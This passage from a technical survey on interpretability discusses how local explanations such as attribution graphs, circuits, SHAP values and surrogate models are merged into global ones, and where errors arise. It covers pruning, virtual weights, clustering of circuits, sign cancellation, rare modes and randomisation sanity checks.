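A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where w is the combined weight of all the direct paths from s to t. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" gets 3 from Texas features, 2 from features for capitals and 1 from an error node. Its total input is 6, and the graph can explain 5 of it.

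Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm drops the signs of the edges and rescales them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If M is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. People then group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand.

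The graph holds for only one prompt, because its error nodes and attention patterns come from that prompt. If a word in the prompt changes, the original model may attend to different tokens, and the weights w change too.

### Testing the graph on the original model

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin." In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which promote "Austin" together with features for naming a capital. The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento."

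If the graph has an edge from A to B, suppressing A will almost always weaken B, because the experiment keeps attention fixed and changes B's input along the same path that the edge describes. It is more informative to test whether the effect continues to later features and to the output. Changing the output often required pushing features well below zero, which suggests that the graph contains only part of the mechanism.

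Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts by switching off every feature in turn. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Long chains of steps in a graph therefore need more checking than short ones.

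Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. A common reason for failure is that the graphs don't explain attention. For example, after a text that mentions "Aunt Sally," Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally." The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally," but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. When another prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

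### Addition over 10,000 prompts

Addition is the best case for going beyond one prompt, because researchers can run the model on every problem of a given size. For "36+59=", the graph has separate paths for the rough size of the answer and for its last digit, which together give 95. On the last-digit path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promotes features for sums ending in 5.

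Ameisen and colleagues then ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activation on a square, with one number along each axis. A feature that depends on one number gives horizontal or vertical stripes, and a feature that depends on the sum gives diagonal ones. The 6-and-9 feature gives a grid of 200 points, one for each pair with those last digits in either order. The researchers had looked at examples in ordinary text and mistaken it for a feature that represents any sum ending in 5. Such a feature would also be active for 7 + 8, and the plot shows that this one is not.

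The plots also helped to explain why the model needs an intermediate step. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is high, so at least one input on the right must be high too. The feature would then also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can recognise "the sum is 5" in one step, so the model uses features for particular pairs of digits instead.

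The results of interventions mostly matched this description. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. But suppressing those for "ends in 9" changed it to 91, when by the same reasoning it should have been 92.

The plots show exactly when each feature is active on these 10,000 prompts, but the model also uses the features in other text. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-and-9 feature active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, and adding 36 to the year before, 1959, gives the volume's year, 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

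### Global weights and interference

Part of each edge is the same on every prompt. A feature always writes to the running total in the same directions, and another always reads from it in the same direction. Multiplying the two gives a virtual weight:

V(s→t) = (Σ W_dec of s, over the layers between s and t) · W_enc of t

These weights describe the whole replacement model without any prompts, but they don't make merging unnecessary, because they leave out everything that passes through attention and they suffer from interference. Millions of features share the same running total, so almost any two have some weight between them, even if the weight never has an effect because the two are never active together. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. In a larger sample, a significant share of even the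 largest positive weights linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

One remedy is to study a narrow set of inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, most of the connections made sense. The other remedy is to weight each connection by how often the two features are active together:

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) · average of (a_s · a_t) / average of a_t

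TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose feature t has an activation of 1 on ten tokens out of 1,000. Feature A has an activation of 2 on the same ten tokens and a virtual weight of 0.5, so its TWERA is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Feature B has a virtual weight of 5 but is never active together with t, so it correctly scores zero. Feature C has a virtual weight of −5 and switches t off whenever it is active, so the two are never active together and C also scores zero, despite its strong effect. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with inhibition and add that TWERA can give a high rank to connections with tiny virtual weights.

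A simpler version of TWERA is much like averaging attribution graphs over many tokens, but it leaves out effects that pass through attention. So a readable set of global weights already involves merging local results, and it depends on the text used for the averages. The networks in Deng and Jin's *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* depend on the text even more. They show which features in Google's Gemma 3 models occur together over a million tokens, but not which features affect others.

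### Merging the graphs of many prompts

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for drawing attribution graphs of open-weight models. It is now easy to produce many graphs, but merging them requires deciding which nodes in different graphs correspond. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The transcoder instead has several narrower features for different contexts, and larger transcoders divide them more finely.

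Pruning can also hide features that prompts share. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the multilingual supernodes, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were in all three pruned graphs. Combining the graphs by keeping only the nodes found in all of them would therefore miss half of those 20 features.

They merged graphs on a larger scale to study how Haiku refuses harmful requests. They drew graphs for 200 harmful prompts, averaged each feature's influence across the graphs, and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. These features also had strong global weights between them. The agreement is encouraging, but both results depend on the same transcoder.

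Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the grouping of nodes over many prompts. They use the model's own neurons, which avoids transcoder errors. For each prompt, they describe a neuron by how much each input token contributes to it and how much it contributes to each likely output. They then compare two neurons on both descriptions, set negative similarities to zero and take the harmonic mean:

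similarity = 2 · input similarity · output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

If two neurons respond to the same words (similarity 0.9) but push the output in opposite directions (similarity −0.8, which ADAG sets to zero), their combined similarity is zero. With an ordinary average it would be 0.45, and the two neurons might end up in the same group. ADAG averages the similarities over all prompts on which both neurons appear, then applies spectral clustering, the method SpRAy uses on heatmaps.

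Arora and colleagues tested ADAG on questions about state capitals, using Llama 3.1 8B. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14% to 20% for standard clustering methods. A language model then described groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin." Its descriptions predicted the groups' effects on the output better than human descriptions did (average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65), and were about as good at predicting which input words mattered.

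The averaging in ADAG has two drawbacks. Neurons that never appear on the same prompt get a similarity of zero, even if they do the same job on different prompts. If two neurons work together on half the prompts and against each other on the rest, their average similarity is middling, which hides both patterns. The state-capital questions all have the same form, so they hardly test the averaging. *Circuit Tracing* found no automatic grouping that worked for every purpose, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also aims only to reduce the manual work.

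Another option is to select graphs instead of merging them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model to annotate the graphs of 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and rate how interesting each one was. The researchers read the ten highest-rated graphs and found two worth presenting. In one, Gemma 2 continued a sentence about a highway with "Fork", part of a river's name, and features for rivers were active although the prompt did not mention water. Unlike SP-LIME, this method does not select for coverage, so the two graphs can't show how common such mechanisms are.

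### Two mechanisms in one averaged circuit

A merged graph can be wrong because the replacement model is wrong or because the graph combines prompts that the model handles differently. If the transcoder lacks a feature, or fixed attention hides a step, the error recurs on every prompt where that feature or step matters, so adding prompts will not remove it. ADAG has no transcoder, but it also leaves out how attention patterns form. One can find the source of an error by comparing the result of an intervention on a prompt with the predictions of the merged graph and of that prompt's own graph. If only the merged graph's prediction is wrong, the error comes from merging.

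An older kind of circuit shows the effect of merging more clearly, because it consists of the model's own attention heads and MLP blocks and needs no replacement model. The usual method estimates how much each connection matters for each example, averages these scores over a dataset and keeps the top connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the dataset contains two tasks. One was addition, and the other was remembering which object is in which box. They scored a circuit C of the full model G as

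score = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and ∅ is the model with every connection disrupted. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. Rai and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it compares outputs, so it is closer to what earlier sections call fidelity. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, with circuits that keep 5% of the connections:

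| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, so you can't tell from its score that it contains two mechanisms. It shares 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. Averaging kept the parts of both mechanisms but lost the information about which inputs use which parts.

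A circuit can also fail to transfer between variants of one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models, for example sentences about two people and sentences about three. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs, neither did. For one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

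As a remedy, they cluster the examples by their connection scores before averaging, then find one circuit per cluster. When they mixed examples from different tasks, every cluster contained examples of only one task. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the method largely separated the two variants, and in four of those pairs the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. Dividing the examples at random produced such circuits in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random division. In these tests, they set the number of clusters to the true number of variants, and they leave open how to assign a new example to a cluster.

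Voting is another way to combine circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a circuit for each of 1,000 inputs and keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits. If 70% of inputs use one mechanism and 30% use another, with no components in common, a threshold of 80% removes both mechanisms and a threshold of 50% keeps only the first. A threshold of 20% keeps both, but doesn't show that they belong to different inputs.

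In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) cluster the circuits of single prompts. Each prompt names two people and stops partway through a sentence in which one gives something to the other, and the model should complete it with the recipient's name. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the prompt named the giver or the recipient first. In Pythia-160M, a research model of similar size, the circuits formed more, smaller clusters, which followed the wording of the prompts. Franco and colleagues represent each cluster by the member circuit with the smallest average distance to the others, much as GAM does with attributions.

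In GPT-2, both clusters used the same attention head to copy the right name, but the head received different signals. With one order of names, it used a signal that marks the second item in a pair, and with the other, it used more general cues about sentence structure. Comparing components alone would not have revealed this difference. A language model generated the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive.

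### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits can also look different when the computation is the same. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports almost no overlap between GPT-2 small's circuits for two groups of sentence templates, although all 1,000 prompts tested subject-verb agreement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows why such low overlap is not enough to conclude that the model computes agreement in two different ways.

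One study gave five Pythia models a copying task and varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data. Three runs per model on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control produced 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band also improved performance in the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also showed that these activations were interchangeable.

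Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits. A model often has several routes to the same result, and the extraction algorithm removes connections one by one, so small differences in the data can change which route survives. Clustering such circuits could produce modes that come from the extraction and don't exist in the model. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. The tests could distinguish the two rules, but they could still have missed very small differences or differences at the level of single features.

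When scoring a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component, including connections that the algorithm rejected, and this can hide the problem. In this study, doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The transfer tests by Rai and colleagues are better evidence of separate modes than low overlap is, because they check whether one group's circuit works on the other group's inputs. The two GPT-2 clusters follow the order of the names too closely to be random noise, but the differences between frequency bands were also systematic. Running each cluster's circuit on the other cluster's prompts would test more directly whether the clusters are separate modes. To deal with variation between runs, Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest extracting the circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear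 in most runs.

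## How errors in the parts and in the combining add up

Keeping only the circuit connections that recur across runs removes errors that vary, but not errors that occur in every run. All composites have this limit. The format of the explanations and the combining rule determine how much local error survives and how much error the combining adds.

| Case | Local explanation | Combining rule | Assignment rule | What gets lost | Main test |
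|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-LIME | Word coefficients from LIME | Select explanations with high feature coverage | None, the user judges | Signs, and modes that use words already shown | People choose the better of two classifiers |
| Averaged SHAP values | Shapley values | Average the absolute values | None, one ranking for all inputs | Signs, interactions, large effects on few inputs | Simulated data with known important features |
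| SpRAy | LRP heatmaps | Group similar heatmaps | Compute a new heatmap and compare it | Cues that change position, very small groups | Altered images |
| GLocalX and GloVE | LORE rules, or concepts for and against | Join overlapping rules, or merge similar concepts | The input meets a rule's conditions | The limits of the evidence for each rule | Agreement with the model's outputs |
| ExplainReduce | Local surrogates | Select surrogates with low loss or high input coverage | Nearest training input | Behaviour that few inputs share | Loss and coverage |
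| Attribution graphs | Graph of one prompt | Average or group nodes over prompts | Usually none | Which prompts use which mechanism | Interventions, mostly on single prompts |

The tests in the last column measure different things, so we can infer little about the other rows from a good result in one. For example, a rule set can match a model's outputs without showing what the model relies on. An intervention can confirm the graph for one prompt, but it doesn't show how many other prompts work the same way.

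### Surrogates: accuracy, coverage and assignment

For a composite that makes predictions, we can put an upper limit on the error. Suppose that for a share c of inputs, the composite contains a surrogate with a loss of at most e, and that no loss can exceed M. If every input gets its best surrogate, then

expected loss ≤ c · e + (1 − c) · M

With e = 0.05, c = 0.9 and M = 1, the limit is 0.045 + 0.1 = 0.145. More than two thirds of it comes from the 10% of inputs that the composite doesn't cover.

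The assignment rule can also send a covered input to the wrong surrogate, where the loss may be as high as M. If this happens to a share a of all inputs, the limit becomes

expected loss ≤ (c − a) · e + (1 − c + a) · M

With a = 0.05, the composite's error rises to 0.0425 + 0.15 = 0.1925. Perfect local surrogates (e = 0) would lower it only to 0.15, while perfect assignment would lower it to 0.145 with the same surrogates. Anyone with a composite like this should therefore work on the assignment rule and the uncovered inputs first.

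The formula gives the worst case, and the actual loss can be much lower. In the worked example for ExplainReduce, surrogates A and C cover five of the six inputs with losses of at most 1, and the largest loss in the matrix is 9. The limit is therefore 2.33, but the average loss is 1.83. Surrogate D covers no inputs, so its limit is 9, yet its average loss is 2. The formula also needs a finite maximum loss, M. The squared Hellinger distance meets this requirement because it cannot exceed 1, but the squared error of a linear surrogate has no maximum, because its prediction for an extreme input can be arbitrarily far off.

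In practice, c is an estimate. If the composite covers 900 of 1,000 held-out inputs, the standard error is about 0.01, so the true coverage could easily be 0.88. A coverage of 0.88 would raise the first limit from 0.145 to 0.164. Coverage measured on the inputs used to select the surrogates is usually too high, because the selection favoured surrogates that happened to fit those inputs.

The value of e depends on where we measure it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* tested this with a small neural network and artificial data with two features, using a separate surrogate for each of 50 inputs on which the network was almost undecided. The average squared loss was 0.054 over all the altered copies but 0.109 on the copies closest to the input. Only about 4% of the copies were that close, so their errors barely affected the overall average. On the closest copies, the surrogates removed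 an average of 26% of the error that a constant prediction would have made, compared with 74% overall. Inputs near a decision boundary are hard to explain, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But if we take e from the overall average, we could badly underestimate the error at the inputs the surrogates are supposed to explain.

Local error itself has two sources, which Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, separate. They explain an input x with a linear formula that uses at most k features and must give the model's exact output at x. Their measure of error is how far the model's output differs, on average, from its output at x among the inputs to which the formula gives the same score. They prove that, with high probability, this error is at most

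(1 + exp(−σ))^k · (v + δ)

where σ sets how closely the altered copies cluster around x, v is the lowest loss that any such formula can reach on the copies, and δ is the error from using a limited number of copies. With five features and σ = 2, the factor in front is about 1.9. More copies make δ smaller, but v remains if no short linear formula fits the model near x. Someone who responds to poor local surrogates by drawing more copies is therefore working on only one of the two sources.

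### Averaged attributions: noise and shared bias

Attributions make no predictions, so they need a different calculation. We can treat the estimated attribution of a feature for one input as the correct value plus two errors. One is a bias b that is the same for every input, and the other is random noise with standard deviation s that is independent from one input to the next. After averaging n explanations, the typical error (the root mean square) is

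√(b² + s²/n)

With noise s = 0.5 and bias b = 0.1, averaging 10,000 explanations cuts the noise to 0.005 but leaves the bias at 0.1. Most of the benefit comes from the first 25 explanations, which reduce the noise to 0.1 and the total error to 0.14. The other 9,975 only reduce the total error to 0.10.

A bias of this size can easily arise with SHAP values. For a linear model that gives a feature a weight of 1, the feature's SHAP value is its value for the input minus its average in the background data. If the feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the background has 100 rows, that average is typically off by about 0.1. The explanations all use the same background, so they all have the same error. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used 100 background rows to explain 2,000 sentences. A larger background would have reduced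 this error, but explaining 20,000 sentences would not have.

Noise that is only partly shared also limits how far averaging can reduce the error. If the noise in any two explanations has a correlation of 0.01, averaging 10,000 of them reduces the noise only to 0.05, ten times as much as would remain if the noise were independent. A correlation that small would be very hard to notice by comparing individual explanations.

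Other shared errors come from the way a local method makes altered copies. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* added random noise to five features from the Adult census records. About 73% of the copies contained a physically impossible value, such as a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. Many people in these data have no capital gains or losses, and random noise makes each of those zeros negative about half the time, which probably explains most of the 73%. A local method that samples this way fits every explanation mainly to impossible records, and explaining more people does not correct this.

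An explanation can be stable and still have a large bias. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compared several methods on simple datasets where the relevant features were known. Noise and correlated features affected LIME less than most of the other methods, but LIME gave two features similar importance when only one of them mattered. Correlation between the features raised SHAP's score for one of them and made that score less stable. Methods that agree can also share a bias. Xie and Al-Moubayed found rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between SHAP and two gradient-based methods, but all three agreed poorly with the measured effects of interventions. Averaging several methods could therefore keep an error that they have in common.

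The definition of an attribution can also cause errors that local explanations share. In examples by Huang and Marques-Silva, exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. A developer can also build a model to mislead some local methods, and a global explanation built from those methods' explanations is then misleading too.

### Dropping the signs

Independent noise cancels in an average only if the explanations keep their signs. Many global rankings use absolute values, and then the noise accumulates. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out that the absolute values of normally distributed SHAP estimates follow a folded normal distribution, in which the negative half lies on top of the positive half. For a feature that the model ignores, with no bias and noise of standard deviation s, the average absolute value is

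s · √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 · s

With s = 0.5, the feature scores about 0.40. A feature that contributes 0.30 to every prediction, with no noise in its attribution, scores 0.30 and ranks below it. Using 10,000 inputs reduces the standard error to 0.003 but leaves the false score at 0.40, so a narrow error bar on a global ranking doesn't show that the ranking is right. Repeating the explanation of each input and averaging the results before dropping the sign lowers the false score, but slowly, since it takes 100 runs per input to bring 0.40 down to 0.04.

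TreeExplainer has no sampling noise, but a similar problem occurs when the model has fitted noise. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, trained random forests to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic and included the passenger's ID as a feature. The ID has no effect on survival, but adding up its absolute attributions from the Saabas method gave it a sizable score, even after Loecher shuffled the IDs at random. SHAP also gave the ID a score above zero.

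The trees did split on the ID, because a feature with a different value for every passenger offers many ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. This score is therefore not clearly wrong as a description of the forest. The error is to conclude that the ID is informative about survival. Loecher removed most of the ID's score by using, for each tree, only passengers left out of its training data, and by multiplying each attribution by the true outcome (1 or 0) before averaging. For those passengers, the ID's attributions were as likely to be positive as negative whatever the outcome, so they cancelled.

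In a larger simulation, Loecher used 50 features, only five of which affected the outcome. The irrelevant features mostly had more distinct values than the relevant ones, which gives a tree more places to split. The usual SHAP ranking put a relevant feature above an irrelevant one 66% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Using only data the trees had not seen raised this to 73%. The figure was only 10% for the standard random forest importance score, which works much like gain, and 92% for the best corrected version.

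*LLpowershap* (2024) avoids absolute values by explaining the model's loss, where the sign of a feature's score shows whether the feature makes predictions better or worse. It also adds several pure-noise features and uses their highest score as a benchmark. This is safer than requiring a score above zero, which noise features often have. Comparing against just one noise feature let more uninformative features pass.

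In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trace this kind of error to the leaves of the trees, where it often begins. For a classifier, a leaf's output is the share of its training examples that belong to the class. If 20 of 60 examples do, the share is 0.333, and adding one example of unknown class puts it between 0.328 and 0.344. If one of three does, the share is also 0.333, but adding an example puts it between 0.25 and 0.50. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of leaf outputs, so a value that depends on small leaves gets a wide interval. Zhu and colleagues use these intervals to correct the scores of uninformative features.

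Keeping the signs can cause the opposite problem, because real effects cancel along with the noise. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured this on GPT-2 small using a sparse autoencoder, which is related to the transcoder and splits a layer's internal state into features. For each of 100 film-review sentences, they switched off features one at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. They compared these effects with the SHAP values for that sentence and with the average SHAP values over many sentences. The table gives the average rank correlations for features that were active in the sentence.

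| What SHAP explained | Explanation | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | That sentence | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Linear classifier | Average | 0.29 | −0.31 |
| Small neural network | That sentence | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Small neural network | Average | 0.37 | −0.44 |

The averages were at least as good as the sentence's own explanation at ranking features by the size of their effects, but they got the direction wrong more often than right. For the linear classifier, the direction is hard to trust because the explained and background sentences came from the same collection. If the average keeps its signs, the values therefore largely cancel, and the sign of what remains is mostly chance.

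All of these correlations are fairly weak, perhaps partly because the SHAP values and the interventions involved different models. The SHAP values explained a separate classifier trained to recognise positive reviews from the features, while the interventions measured the language model's preference between two words. This mismatch affects both rows for each classifier, so it gives more reason to doubt the absolute level of the correlations than the gap between local and average explanations.

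### Rare modes

A composite can't contain a mode that none of its local explanations came from. If a mode makes up a share p of the inputs, the chance that n random inputs include none from it is

(1 − p)^n

A random sample of 200 inputs has a 0.13 probability of missing a mode that covers 1% of the inputs, and a sample of 500 has a 0.007 probability. If a model has ten such modes, a sample of 200 misses at least one of them about three times in four.

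A single example of a mode is often not enough. A sample of 500 contains five inputs from a 1% mode on average, but has fewer than five about 44% of the time. It takes roughly 900 inputs to be 95% sure of getting at least five. Even five may be too few for SpRAy, which would link each of 500 heatmaps to its six nearest neighbours. Every member of a group of five would then have at least two links to heatmaps outside the group, which makes the group harder to separate. Very small groups were one likely reason for SpRAy's failures in Delzer and Bender's experiments.

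The combining rule can also drop a mode that is well represented in the sample. Adding a surrogate for a 1% mode raises ExplainReduce's coverage by at most one percentage point, so a small budget goes to larger groups first. Even if the composite's loss is at its maximum, M = 1, across the whole mode, this adds only 0.01 to the average loss, so a user who looks only at the average has no reason to suspect that a mode is missing.

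Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that sparse autoencoders can reproduce most of the variance in a dataset while missing most of the features that generated it. They made artificial data by combining 3,200 known features, some of which were thousands of times more common than others, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder to recover them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all common ones. Each autoencoder had room for all 3,200 features, so a lack of space did not cause the failure.

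Feature frequency was not the only cause. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, one kind of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features, while another recovered three of the 3,200 and still reproduced 67% of the variance. These experiments show that a sparse dictionary can reproduce its data fairly well with the wrong features, though they did not test the transcoders behind attribution graphs.

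### Why high fidelity does not prove faithfulness

The autoencoders could reach a similar score with different features because many combinations of features give nearly the same total. Correlated inputs allow the same thing in a surrogate, as the lamp did in the switch model, and the correlation does not have to be perfect. Take a model that uses an applicant's income and ignores the value of their house. Suppose we rescale both to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.95, and the model's output is simply the rescaled income. A surrogate that outputs the house value instead has an average squared loss of

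2 − 2 · 0.95 = 0.1

A constant prediction has a loss of 1, so this surrogate removes 90% of the error even though its only input is a feature that the model doesn't use.

Surrogates that mix the two features have a lower loss than one that uses house value alone. If a surrogate gives income a weight of w and house value a weight of 1 − w, the loss is 0.1 · (1 − w)², so equal weights give 0.025. With a tolerance of 0.1, every w from 0 to 1 passes. Changing house value by one unit while keeping income fixed distinguishes these surrogates, because the model's output stays the same while each surrogate predicts a change of 1 − w. Testing on new applicants does not help if income and house value have the same correlation among them.

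Combining local explanations can turn this ambiguity into a false finding. If the local method always splits importance equally between the two features, the average gives house value half of it, and thousands of consistent explanations seem to confirm that result. If the local method keeps only one of two similar features, as the lasso tends to do, it may select income for some applicants and house value for others. A grouping method can then find two modes when the model has only one.

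*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* measured the same kind of ambiguity on the Adult data. It explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people and varied how the local method drew the altered copies. The surrogates' coefficients changed without a comparable change in their loss on held-out copies. The ambiguity matters less to a user who only wants predictions, because any surrogate with a low loss is good enough for that.

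### Randomising the model's weights

One way to test a local method is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with heatmaps for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

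Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's later layers, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back to the input, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

After the model's layers were randomised, integrated gradients heatmaps still looked similar and ranked the pixels by absolute value in a similar order. This similarity came mostly from the image itself, because the method multiplies by the pixel values. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. GAM drops the signs of integrated gradients before grouping them, so it may discard the part that depends most on what the model has learned.

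Later work questioned how much the test shows. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) got a result closer to the original. On images, every method that leaves gradients unmodified during the backward pass responded to the randomisation.

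Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two more fundamental objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, which does badly on the test. They proved that random noise gets an excellent score on the test, because two unrelated noise heatmaps have almost no similarity. They also argued that a faithful heatmap should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain grass, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a good heatmap should leave the patch blank before and after the upper layers are randomised. In some networks with connections that skip layers, randomising a single layer also left many of the network's outputs largely unchanged.

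Binder and colleagues then blurred patches of the images in the order given by each heatmap. LRP and Guided Backpropagation were better than several gradient-based methods at identifying the patches that mattered, although they had ranked below those methods in the randomisation test. The randomisation test is therefore a poor way to rank methods. It gives better grounds for rejecting a method whose explanations barely change when all the weights are random, because the argument about intact lower layers no longer applies.

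Clear labels on the nodes of a merged graph are not good evidence that the graph describes something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the score measured how well the description identified the text where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. However, features from the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

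Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of whether the features allow precise edits to the model's behaviour. If an intervention also works with random features, its success does not show that the trained autoencoder found the right ones.

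The same idea can test a whole composite. We could run SpRAy on a network with random weights, using the same images, grid and clustering settings. Any groups that remain must come from the images, the network's architecture or the method. For a ranking of features, we could train the model on shuffled labels and repeat the averaging to see how high a feature can score when there is nothing to learn.

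### Planted modes, held-out inputs and interventions

Randomisation can reveal groups that should not be in a composite, but it cannot show whether the composite includes the right ones. To test this, researchers can plant a known mode by adding a cue to the training data. Before judging the composite, they have to check that the model's output responds to the cue. The model may not have learned to use it, and a composite that leaves it out may then be correct.

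Xie and Al-Moubayed ran this check on 100 pairs of sentences, either deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence or adding a sentiment clause to a neutral one. The model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions, so the model's response was itself an imperfect standard. The attributions identified the features whose activity had changed fairly well for additions, with a score of 0.79 where chance is 0.50, but the score for deletions was only 0.52. A mode defined by something missing, such as horse photographs without a source tag, may therefore be harder to find than one defined by something present.

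Planted modes also tend to suit the method, as the linear clusters suited ExplainReduce. A harder test would plant a mode that the format cannot express, a mode covering 1% of the inputs, or two correlated cues, only one of which the model uses.

Held-out inputs can show at which step a composite of surrogates loses accuracy. This takes three average losses on the same held-out inputs:

- L1, when each input gets the best surrogate from the full set of local explanations
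- L2, when each input gets the best surrogate from the composite
- L3, when the assignment rule chooses the surrogate.

The loss in use is L3 = L1 + (L2 − L1) + (L3 − L2). The terms are, in order, the loss that remains with the full set, the loss from reducing the set, and the loss from assignment. If L1, L2 and L3 average 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, reducing the set adds 0.03 and assignment adds 0.04. Accidental matches are most common with the full set, so L1 is usually too low, which makes the local error look too small and the loss from reducing the set look too large.

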